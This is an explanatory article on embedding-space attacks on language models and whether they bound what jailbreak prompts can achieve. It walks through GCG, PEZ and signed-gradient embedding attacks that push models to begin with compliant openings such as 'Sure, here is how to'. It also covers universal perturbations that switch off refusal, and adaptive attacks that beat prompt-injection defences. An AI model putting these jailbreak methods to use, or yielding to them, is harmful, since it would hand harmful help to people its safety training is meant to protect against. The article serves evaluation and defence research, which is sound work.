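# Embedding-space attacks as upper bounds on what jailbreak prompts can do

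## Tokens, embeddings and the problem of testing a defence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text, some of which explains how to do harm. Developers then train them to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. A defence against jailbreaks is training or another change intended to keep the model refusing. The usual way to test a defence is to attack the defended model and count how often the attack succeeds.

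That count depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, and there are far more possible prompts than anyone can test. Some researchers therefore use an attack that no ordinary user could carry out. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and someone who has the model's files can change those numbers directly, without finding words that produce them. These researchers reason that a model that withstands this stronger attack should also withstand prompts, so the attack's success rate is an upper bound on what prompts can achieve. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, built a test of this kind, with adjustable limits on the attacker, to evaluate their own defence.

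### From text to probabilities

One of the models that Easley and Farquhar attacked was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google DeepMind with about nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When a user enters the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary. The model's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the vocabulary size as 256,128 entries. Common words usually have their own entry, so the question becomes about six tokens, five words and a question mark. The chat software then adds a few control tokens, which users cannot alter, to mark where the user's turn starts and stops and where the model's turn starts. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes an attack harder, because the attacker's text never sits directly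 before the reply.

At this stage a token is only a row number in a table. The model looks up that row to get the token's embedding, which in Gemma 2 9B is a vector of 3,584 numbers. The whole table holds about 918 million numbers, a tenth of the model's parameters. Without the control tokens, the question has six tokens, which become 6 × 3,584 = 21,504 numbers.

The model passes these vectors through 42 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model scores each of the 256,128 tokens by comparing the last position's vector with every row of the embedding table, which Gemma reuses for this step. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends its turn.

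The lookup is the only step that restricts the model's input to real text. A user can put only 256,128 different vectors at each position, out of all the vectors that 3,584 numbers could form, but the later layers will process any of those vectors, whether or not it came from the table. Those layers are also smooth, so a tiny change to one of the 21,504 numbers makes a tiny change to the output probabilities. An attacker who can bypass the lookup can exploit both properties.

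### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies. A *judge*, which may be a person or a program, decides what counts as complying. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard set of harmful requests and tests, write the rate for a given behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

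where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply to one of them, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Even the choice of $T$ matters. With the simple word-matching judges of earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues could move the success rate by up to 30% by changing the length of the reply, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

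Word-matching judges make crude mistakes. The one that Carlini and colleagues used looked for toxic words, and it counted a success when a model swore and then added that it was kidding. Most evaluators now have a second language model read the reply. For their embedding-space attack, Easley and Farquhar used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which divided its probability among refusal, harmless redirection, nonsense and harmful compliance. A reply counted as a success if harmful compliance got more than 0.6, a threshold they calibrated against human judgment. They included the nonsense category because some defences make a model produce gibberish under attack, and a judge without that option might mark gibberish as harmful.

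*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from attacked models and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The human labellers used a five-level scale from refusal to full compliance and counted level three, partial compliance, and above as harmful. The judges would look better in everyday use, because the researchers collected labels only for replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they expected human labellers mostly to agree with that judge on the replies it had classed as safe. But a reported success rate counts flagged replies as successes, so the errors tend to inflate it.

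Rates also differ in what they count. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three variants: the average over several attempts at each request, the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds, and the share on which any of several kinds of attack succeeds. The first two can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the average is 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. More attempts also give an error-prone judge more chances to label a harmless reply harmful.

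Claiming that one attack's success rate is an upper bound on another's means comparing the two rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons are meaningful only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They were writing about prompt attacks, but the condition seems just as necessary here. Easley and Farquhar's two rates do not fully meet it. Human raters who did not know which method had produced a reply judged the token attack, which counted as successful if any of up to ten tries succeeded, while Gemini graded the embedding-space attack.

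### Searching for a prompt

A *token attack* is a search for a sequence of real tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. People do this by hand, with role-play and cover stories. The automated searches described below need *white-box access*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines this as full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, a view of its internal states and the ability to compute gradients. A *gradient* gives, for each number the attacker might change, the rate at which some measure of the attack's failure would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this measure most steeply.

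The measure, or *loss*, has to be something the attacker can compute, and "the model complies" is too vague for that. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is how to", followed by the request:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

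Here $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt, $x^{*}$ is the desired opening of $H$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to that opening. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening repeats the request because a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also raise the probability of a bare "Sure". Easley and Farquhar use the first 16 tokens of a harmful reply prepared in advance as the opening.

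With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ sequences of length $n$. For Gemma's vocabulary and 20 tokens, that is about $10^{108}$. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Gradients make it manageable to search enormous spaces, as in neural network training, but a gradient does not pass through a discrete choice. Token 5,001 is not a slightly larger version of token 5,000, and there is nothing halfway between them. An attacker can compute the gradient at a token's embedding, but a small step along it leads to a vector that belongs to no token.

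Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), gets around this by using the gradient to shortlist token swaps. The attacker adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens to the request. For each position in the suffix, the attacker multiplies the gradient at the embedding by every row of the embedding table, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry took that position. The attacker keeps the $k$ most promising entries per position, draws a random batch of single-token swaps from them, runs the model on each to get its true loss, keeps the best, and repeats the process. Every intermediate result is a sequence of real tokens, so the search can stop at any point with a usable attack. The search is slow, however. Nasr and colleagues report that a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries.

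PEZ, which Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed for finding image-generation prompts and for text classification, keeps a continuous version of the prompt alongside the discrete one. The continuous version $P$ is a list of vectors that can lie anywhere. Before every forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), the algorithm replaces each vector with the nearest token's embedding, a step called *projection*, and this gives a second list $P'$. The model runs on $P'$. The algorithm then computes the gradient there but applies it to the continuous version:

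$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}$$

with $\gamma$ setting the size of the step. One step may be too small to change which token is nearest, but $P$ keeps its progress, and enough steps in one direction eventually tip it over to a new token. Earlier methods overwrote the vector with its projection after each update and could get stuck on the same token. PEZ pays for this with a mismatch, since a slope measured at $P'$ need not be right at $P$. A last projection turns the result into real tokens. Easley and Farquhar ran PEZ for 5,000 steps with 60 tokens placed before or after each harmful request.

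### What a failed search leaves open

Suppose an evaluator runs one of these searches against a defended model and it fails on every request. Either no prompt works, or some prompts do and the search missed them. The evaluator's number is a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{search}} \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{worst case}}$$

where the right-hand side is the share of requests for which at least one permitted prompt gets the model to comply. Any successful prompt the search finds counts towards both sides. Prompts it does not find count only towards the right, and nothing in the result indicates how many there are. (Even this inequality assumes a sound judge, because false positives can push the left side above the right.)

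Carlini and colleagues measured how often a search fails to find a token sequence that exists. They used brute force on GPT-2, a small early model, to collect cases in which they knew that some token sequence would make it output a particular rare token. Of two leading search methods of the time, ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the methods could use ten times as many tokens, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. An evaluator who trusted ARCA would have wrongly declared most of these outputs unreachable.

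The same paper reports that neither method succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, and conjectures that a better search would do much more. GCG came out the next month, and Zou and colleagues used it to elicit 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first paper tried to elicit toxic words and the second harmful instructions. But Zou and colleagues also compared several searches on one task, making the model reproduce a given harmful string exactly. GCG succeeded 88% of the time, an older method called AutoPrompt 25%, and PEZ 0%.

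That last result matters for interpreting Easley and Farquhar, because their token attack is PEZ. Their version uses more tokens and more tries, and it gets past the released Gemma model on more than half of requests. Still, a near-zero success rate for PEZ against a defence is weak evidence that no prompt would work. Two years after GCG, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient-based searches over text unreliable, and they found that many published defences had looked strong largely because they were tested with weak attacks.

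Better token attacks would still give only lower bounds on what jailbreak prompts can do. Che and colleagues instead borrow a rule from safety engineering, which is to test critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet in use. Engineers design a building to carry several times its intended load, so they do not need to predict exactly how its occupants will arrange the furniture. For a language model, this means letting the evaluator do things that no user can, such as changing the model's internal states or its weights. Che and colleagues then test whether success with these attacks predicts success with prompts.

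Changing embeddings is one of the mildest of these interventions, since it alters only the input to the first layer and leaves the model itself unchanged. The analogy with buildings needs some care, however, because a test load and an everyday load can be compared directly by weight. An embedding attack is a test at least as severe as any prompt only if the attacker is allowed to choose the embeddings of every possible prompt, and the search finds an attack that works at least as well as the best prompt.

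## How an attack on embeddings works without returning to tokens

An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that enter a model's first layer and never turns them back into text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, presented it as a threat because anyone who downloads an open model can feed it vectors they choose, so someone who wants malicious code or propaganda from it doesn't need a prompt that works. Evaluators have since adopted the attack as a test. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, use prompt attacks to represent realistic threats and embedding-space attacks as "worst-case stress tests".

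A criminal using the attack only needs a run to succeed, but an evaluator reports a success rate, which depends on settings that are easy to overlook.

### One run, step by step

The evaluator freezes the model's weights and adjusts the input, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit a text. The adjustable part of the input is a block of vectors. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, start with the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks, after finding that the starting point made little difference. Easley and Farquhar start with the embeddings of the harmful request.

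Like GCG, the attack also needs a target opening for the model's response. Schwinn and colleagues use a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. Easley and Farquhar use a 16-token target. They call that length somewhat arbitrary, but models are most likely to refuse in the first few tokens, and 16 are enough to tell compliance from refusal.

The evaluator scores the current vectors by placing the target's ordinary embeddings after them and running the model once. The loss is the same cross-entropy that GCG uses, averaged over the target's tokens. For a 16-token target, the model would produce the exact target about once in 80 trillion samples at a loss of 2, and about once in five at a loss of 0.1.

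A backward pass through the model then gives the slope of the loss for every adjustable number at once. Schwinn and colleagues update the vectors with

$$e_{adv}^{\,t+1} = e_{adv}^{\,t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i \,\|\, e_{adv}^{\,t}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

Here $e^i$ holds the embeddings of request $i$, which stay fixed, and $e_{adv}^{\,t}$ holds the adjustable vectors after $t$ steps. The symbol $\|$ places the second block after the first. $F$ is the frozen model, $y$ is the target, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjustable vectors. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1, and $\alpha$ is the step size, 0.001 in the experiments.

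Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, every coordinate of every adjustable vector moves the same distance in each step, whether its slope is steep or barely measurable. With 20 free vectors in a model as wide as Gemma 2 9B, each step would change 71,680 numbers, whereas GCG changes one token at a time. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent scaled by the gradient's length, momentum and Adam (a common optimiser that adapts the step for each coordinate), and found the signed version the most stable. In their 2023 experiments, attacks without the sign still succeeded but needed about ten times as many steps.

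The last setting is the stopping rule. An evaluator can stop as soon as the model produces the target, or run a fixed number of steps, such as 200 in the 2024 experiments on harmful requests or 500 in Easley and Farquhar's. The model then writes a reply to the altered input, and a judge scores it. A low loss doesn't guarantee success, because the target covers only the opening of the reply and the model may go on to refuse or ramble. Still, in one attack on Meta's chat model Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier flagged more replies when the loss was lower.

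### The step that PEZ adds

PEZ, the token attack that Easley and Farquhar use, runs almost the same loop, but adds a projection onto the nearest tokens before each forward pass. The embedding attack skips this projection, so every small update changes what the model receives, and the slope is correct for the point where the attack applies it.

Easley and Farquhar's two experiments differ in more than this step. The PEZ attack can fill 60 extra positions, while the embedding-space attack adds none and instead changes the request's own embeddings. The embedding-space attack also runs for 500 steps rather than 5,000, uses a learning rate of 0.2 rather than 1, and ignores gradient coordinates below a small threshold. An attacker without the 60 extra positions cannot reproduce the PEZ prompts, which matters for any claim that one attack's success rate bounds the other's.

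### Which vectors the attack may change

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues considered changing either every embedding in the prompt or only a fixed set of added ones. In 2024, they chose to leave the request unchanged and add 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after it, because they were worried about overfitting. The loss depends only on the opening of the reply, so an attack that can change the request might reach a low loss by destroying the request's meaning. The model would then produce the opening but nothing sensible after it. In the earlier experiments, some replies had already got stuck repeating a single phrase.

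Another 2024 experiment by Schwinn and colleagues suggests that the worry was reasonable. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The attack aimed to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer, so the model had to supply the fact itself. Attacks tailored to single questions, using the model's normal output, recovered 20% of answers with one free vector, 16.4% with five and 14.5% with twenty. Adding vectors made the opening easier to produce but did not help the attack recover the answers.

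In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), Li, Fung and colleagues tested the option that Schwinn and colleagues had avoided, changing the request's own embeddings. They attacked four chat models, with a mild penalty for moving far from the starting point, and counted a success only if two language-model judges both classified the reply as harmful. On AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of 520 harmful requests, this attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of requests, depending on the model. In the same paper's tests, the appended-vector attack succeeded on 18% to 49%.

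The comparison behind this apparent win for changing the request is uneven. Li and colleagues' attack can adjust more positions and gets up to four passes at each request, each with a different target, while the appended-vector attack gets one pass. For the first pass alone, they report only a cruder score, the share of replies without a refusal phrase. On that score, the appended vectors did better on three of the four models (83% against 62% on Llama 3.2, for example), and the fourth was nearly a tie. The experiment therefore does not settle which positions make the stronger attack. It does show that changing a request's embeddings need not destroy its meaning, since the judges agreed that 64% of the replies, over this and a second set of requests, were harmful answers to what the prompt had asked.

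The choice also affects how much power the attacker has on each request. If the attack changes the request's own embeddings, the attacker can adjust more numbers when the request is longer. In Gemma 2 9B, a ten-token request has 35,840 adjustable numbers and a thirty-token request has 107,520. If the attack appends vectors instead, the attacker can adjust the same amount for every request.

### One perturbation per request, or one for all

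An *individual* attack finds new vectors for each request. A *universal* attack finds a single set of vectors that lowers the average loss over $N$ requests:

$$\min_{e_{adv}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i \| e_{adv}),\, y^i\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{e_{adv}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i \| e_{adv}),\, y^i\big)$$

where $y^i$ is the target for request $i$. For bounding what prompts can do, the individual attack is the relevant one, because a jailbreaker is free to write a new prompt for every request. The universal attack measures something else, namely whether one fixed addition can switch off refusal in general. It often can. Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors on a quarter of the AdvBench requests and tried them on the other three quarters. On each of the four models they attacked, at least 97.7% of the unseen requests succeeded at some point in the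 run. On Llama 2, the universal attack got further than retraining the model to remove its refusals, with 93.6% after 90 steps against 88.8% for 50 steps of fine-tuning.

### With or without a size limit

Schwinn and colleagues set no explicit limit on how far the vectors may move, because they wanted to find the model's worst-case behaviour. But their attack takes 200 steps of 0.001 each, so no coordinate can end up more than 0.2 from where it began.

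Many researchers who attack image classifiers set an explicit limit, usually written $\varepsilon$, and some work on language models does the same. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, keep the altered embeddings within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original ones. In one version the limit applies to each coordinate separately:

$$|e_k - e_k^{0}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every coordinate } k$$

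where $e^0$ is the original embedding. If a step would take a coordinate past the limit, the attack can simply set it back to the edge.

For images, the limit keeps the change too small for a person to see. Nobody looks at embeddings, so here the limit mainly changes what the attack tests. Without a limit, the attack tests whether any input vectors make the model comply, while with a small $\varepsilon$ it tests whether the model's refusal survives small disturbances around one prompt. The second test is useful, and some defences train against such disturbances, but a limit smaller than the gaps between tokens excludes every other prompt, so the attack cannot bound what prompts can do. Li and colleagues' penalty discourages large moves without forbidding them.

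### The results of 2023 and 2024

In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues got the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to produce the agreeable opening for 100% of the AdvBench requests. This figure doesn't measure how many of the replies went on to be harmful.

The 2024 paper goes further. Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral 7B and Llama Guard on the same requests, and checked the replies for refusal phrases such as "Sorry". They used two measures for individual attacks. *First affirmative response* scores a single reply per request, taken at the first step where the target appears. *Cumulative success* scores the reply at every tenth step and counts the request as a success if any of these replies passes. The results, in per cent, were:

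| Model | Measure | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Cumulative | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | First affirmative | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Vicuna | Cumulative | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Vicuna | First affirmative | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Mistral | Cumulative | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Mistral | First affirmative | 93.1 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Llama Guard | Cumulative | 100 | 100 | 100 |
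| Llama Guard | First affirmative | 94.6 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

In the paper's text, Schwinn and colleagues summarise these results as 100% cumulative success on every model except Vicuna, where the attack reached 99.4% with one attacked token. That is right if each model is attacked with the number of vectors that worked best against it. With a single vector, the attack on Llama 2 failed for about a tenth of requests. The Llama 2 row is also the most informative, because Llama Guard is a classifier for unsafe text and the Mistral model was the base version, so neither is a chat assistant trained to refuse.

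Cumulative success is higher because the attack gets about twenty chances instead of one. The vectors keep changing during the run, so each check tests a slightly different attack. When the target first appears, the model may barely favor agreeing and can still refuse a sentence later. Another version of the vectors may avoid that refusal. On Llama 2 with 20 vectors, the rate rises from 68.5% to 100%. Part of the gain may be spurious, though, because the phrase check also passes nonsense and is run about twenty times.

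Vectors from later steps of an attack are not reliably better than those from earlier steps. In the universal attacks, Schwinn and colleagues found that the final step did worse than earlier ones. On Vicuna with 20 vectors, the attack succeeded on 71.2% of requests at the last step and on 97.7% at some checked step. Scoring only the last step would have made Vicuna look much safer than it was. Most tools for this kind of testing evaluate only the last candidate or the one with the lowest loss, which can create a similar problem, so the toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) scores every step by default.

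The 2024 results also contain direct evidence that the search missed some attacks. With one free vector on Llama 2, the individual attack reached 89.4% cumulative success and the universal attack 99.6%. The individual attack could have used any vector the universal attack found for a single request. If the phrase check identifies successes correctly, the best possible individual attack would therefore succeed on at least 99.6% of requests, at least ten points more than the search achieved.

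A later replication shows how much the rest of the procedure affects the results. Li and colleagues ran the appended-vector attack on the same Llama 2 chat model with the same 520 requests, and scored one final reply per request. Only 41% of replies avoided refusal phrases, while both judges rated 49% harmful. The harmful rate can be higher because harmful replies sometimes include a warning that the phrase check counts as a refusal. On Llama 3.2, 83% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but both judges rated only 18% harmful. The near-perfect rates reported in 2024 are best read as evidence that these models could easily be made to stop refusing, not as the share of requests for which they would give useful help.

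The claim about speed has held up better. Individual attacks needed nine steps on average to get the agreeable opening. Schwinn and colleagues report that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

### How much the rate depends on the optimiser

An embedding-space search, like a token search, can miss an input that would have succeeded. Smooth gradients make this less likely but do not rule it out. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best embedding-space attack could do, and papers from 2026 show that the gap can be large.

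Ciosek and colleagues ran signed-gradient attacks with different numbers of steps on HarmBench requests that the models refused without an attack. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, one large step succeeded on 12.6% of requests and ten smaller steps succeeded on 35.6%. The same change raised the rate from 24.5% to 72.1% for the older Qwen2.5-3B and from 18.6% to 49.3% for Llama 2. All three rates were still rising between five and ten steps, so more steps might have raised them further. In a smaller test on 50 requests from another benchmark, the rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 6% after five steps to 30% after ten, though the model's defences hadn't changed.

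Adding steps does not always help. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) studies attacks other than language-model jailbreaks. In it, the success rate of a repeated signed-gradient attack peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after twenty. The paper attributes the drop to the step size never shrinking. If a coordinate is at 0.0004 and its best value is 0, a signed step of 0.001 takes it to −0.0006, the next step takes it back to 0.0004, and it keeps jumping across 0 without reaching it. Schwinn and colleagues' update also uses a constant step size, which may partly explain why their final vectors did worse than earlier ones, though they did not test this.

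A different search can also find attacks that gradient descent misses. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that, across six models, gradient-optimised appended vectors succeeded on an average of 81% of requests, while another embedding-space search succeeded on all of them.

Evaluators can at least check whether their own search had stopped improving. *Steerable by Design* (2026) does this for a related task, in which the attack tries to stop a language model from following a steering signal. The model under test, MANCELLE-3B, kept 81% of its steering after both 64 and 256 steps of an unrestricted attack. When the attack could use only vectors inside a convex hull (the set of weighted averages of given vectors), its loss on MANCELLE-3B levelled off after about 64 steps, but on several of the comparison models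 it was still falling at step 256. More steps would therefore probably have hurt the comparison models more, so the paper's conclusion that MANCELLE-3B is sturdier still holds. If the loss had levelled off on the comparison models but not on MANCELLE-3B, the same number of steps would have made the weaker model look stronger.

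## When a continuous attack bounds every token attack

An embedding-space attack that always found the best possible vectors would set an upper bound on what any prompt of the same length could do. A prompt reaches the model's first layer as a list of vectors, so a perfect search over all such lists would include every prompt of that length. Before applying this argument to a real success rate, an evaluator has to check which prompts the attack covers, what counts as success, how good the search is, and whether any limit on the attacker excludes real tokens.

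### The argument in two lines

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) splits a language model into two functions, one that turns tokens into embeddings and one that turns embeddings into scores for the next token. An embedding-space attack needs only the second.

Let $t$ be a prompt of $n$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, let $E(t)$ be its embeddings, and let $e$ be any list of $n$ vectors with $d$ numbers each. Let $S(e)$ be the attack's score, for example the probability that the model complies with a particular harmful request when it receives $e$. Then

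$$\sup_{e \,\in\, \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} S(e) \;\ge\; \max_{t \,\in\, \mathcal{V}^n} S(E(t))$$

The left side is the supremum, the smallest number that no score exceeds. There are infinitely many lists of vectors, so scores may get arbitrarily close to that number without any list reaching it. There are only finitely many prompts of length $n$, so one of them has the highest score, and that score is the right side.

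The proof is short:

1. For every prompt $t$, $E(t)$ is a list of $n$ vectors with $d$ numbers each, so $S(E(t)) \le \sup_e S(e)$.
2. Line 1 applies to the highest-scoring prompt too, so $\max_t S(E(t)) \le \sup_e S(e)$.

A toy vocabulary makes this concrete. Take three tokens, A, B and C, with two-dimensional embeddings (0, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 2), and consider prompts of one token. Let the score be

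$$S(x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + (x-2)^2 + (y-2)^2}$$

which is a single hill with its peak at (2, 2). Token A scores 0.11, B scores 0.17 and C scores 0.5, so the best prompt is C. An attacker who can choose any point picks (2, 2) and scores 1. With two-token prompts there would be nine prompts, each a point in a four-dimensional space, and the inequality would hold in the same way.

It carries over from one request to a success rate. Let $c_i(e)$ be 1 if the vectors $e$ make the model comply with request $i$, and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds for each request separately, so it holds for the average:

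$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sup_{e}\, c_i(e) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{t}\, c_i(E(t))$$

The right side is the share of requests for which some prompt of the permitted length works, which is the number an evaluator wants. A tokenizer never produces some of the sequences in $\mathcal{V}^n$ from typed text, but excluding those sequences cannot raise the right side.

In optimisation, a *relaxation* replaces a hard problem with an easier one that permits more answers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the word for attacks on a model's inner layers, where real inputs cannot produce every possible internal state. They hope that failures which are hard to find by searching over inputs will be easier to find in this larger space. But some of the failures found there may not correspond to any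 input.

### Which prompts the attack covers

The inequality compares lists with the same number of embeddings. Easley and Farquhar's embedding-space attack changes the request's own embeddings, so for a ten-token request it covers every ten-token prompt. There are about $10^{54}$ of these in Gemma's vocabulary, and most have nothing to do with the request. But their token attack, PEZ, adds 60 tokens to the request, which makes a list of 70 embeddings that the embedding-space attack cannot reach, so the proof does not apply to PEZ.

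Easley and Farquhar also give another reason for thinking that their embedding-space attack bounds PEZ: its attacker controls many more bits. At 16 bits per number, the embeddings of a ten-token request in Gemma 2 9B hold 573,440 bits, while a choice of 60 tokens amounts to about 1,080. This makes it plausible that the embedding-space attack is stronger, but an attacker with more options doesn't necessarily have all of the other attacker's options. For example, someone who can pick any of a million numbers between 0 and 1 has far more choice than someone who can pick only 5, 6 or 7, but can't pick any of those three.

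An evaluator could close this gap by adding 60 free vectors and letting the attack also change the request's own embeddings. The attack would then cover every PEZ prompt for that request, whether the extra tokens came before or after it. Schwinn and colleagues' version, with 20 free vectors after an unchanged request, covers every 20-token suffix that GCG could find, but no prefixes or rewordings of the request. An attack on 70 positions doesn't strictly cover shorter prompts, because there may be no vector that acts like a missing token. To get a bound over all lengths, an evaluator would have to run the attack at each length and take the best result.

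Rewordings matter because people who write jailbreaks by hand rarely just add gibberish to the original request. They wrap it in a story or ask for something that sounds more innocent, and the result is usually longer. Easley and Farquhar's space includes rewordings with exactly as many tokens as the request, but not longer ones. Easley and Farquhar leave paraphrasing attacks out of their evaluation, partly because they found the successes marginal. In one of their examples, a paraphrasing tool turned a request for ways to cause an undetected leak from a high-security laboratory into a request for legal methods of detecting unauthorised access. The answer to the second request is less useful to a criminal, though it could still do some harm. That may be a good reason to leave such attacks out, but the bound then does not extend to them.

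Even a very powerful single-message attack may not bound what an attacker can do over a conversation, where each message and reply depends on what came before. To cover every conversation, an evaluator would need free vectors in each of the attacker's messages. Che and colleagues compared their single-turn attacks with a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs on nine models. The success rates correlated, but the single-turn attacks did not tend to do better, even though some of them retrained the model's weights.

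### What counts as success

The two sides of the inequality must also use the same score. Easley and Farquhar's attack minimises the loss on the first 16 tokens of a prepared reply, but an evaluator wants to measure harmful compliance. If $S$ is the probability of those 16 tokens, the inequality still holds, but it bounds only how likely a prompt can make that opening. A prompt that gets the model to answer in French, or through a character in a story, may produce a harmful reply that begins differently. A model could therefore resist every attempt to force the opening and still be easy to jailbreak.

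Easley and Farquhar avoid the worst of this by having a judge grade the finished reply. But their search still follows the gradient of the opening's probability, which is not what the judge grades. Suppose one list of vectors gives the opening a probability of 0.9 but leads to a nonsensical reply, while another gives it a probability of only 0.1 but gets the model to comply in other words. The search selects the first list, the judge marks it as a failure, and the evaluator wrongly records that no attack could break the request. Schwinn and colleagues' success rate on Llama 2 was much higher when they graded replies throughout the run, which suggests that grading a single reply can miss many such cases.

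The mismatch can also raise the rate. Che and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether attacks could recover dangerous biological knowledge that other researchers' methods were supposed to have removed from a model. An attacker who optimises vectors for one question at a time can push the model towards the right letter, and would get full marks even from a model that knows no biology. To rule out this "answer-forcing", as they call it, Che and colleagues used only universal attacks, since one fixed set of vectors can't contain the answers to questions it was not optimised for. Their results are therefore better evidence of what the model knows, but they cannot bound what prompts tailored to single questions could do.

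Answer-forcing is a smaller worry when the target is a 16-token opening, because the model has to write the rest of the reply itself. It would become serious if an evaluator used the whole harmful reply as the target, because the attacker would then supply the content that the judge finds.

### How good the search is

The supremum is a property of the model, and nobody has measured it for a large language model. Evaluators instead run gradient descent and count the successes it finds. In the toy example, a search that starts at token A and stops halfway to the peak, at (1, 1), reaches a score of 0.33. Token C scores 0.5, so the search result is not an upper bound on token attacks, even though the supremum is.

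For success rates, write "found" for what a search achieved and "best" for what a perfect search would achieve. Assuming sound judges and matching positions, this much is certain:

$$\mathrm{ASR}^{\text{found}}_{\text{emb}} \le \mathrm{ASR}^{\text{best}}_{\text{emb}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ASR}^{\text{found}}_{\text{tok}} \le \mathrm{ASR}^{\text{best}}_{\text{tok}} \le \mathrm{ASR}^{\text{best}}_{\text{emb}}$$

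None of this determines whether the embedding rate that the evaluator found is above or below either of the token rates. Running both attacks and finding that the embedding-space attack succeeds more often doesn't show that the bound holds. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, the best vectors would break 95 and the best prompts 60, but the evaluator's embedding search breaks 30 and the token search breaks 10. The embedding search beats the token search, but the 30 requests it breaks are only half of what the best prompts would break, so its success rate is not an upper bound for prompts.

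Gaps this large do occur. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add text to the prompt to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. A benchmark's fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adaptive search over text succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people beat the defences in every scenario. An embedding-space attack can therefore outperform a weak token attack without being strong itself.

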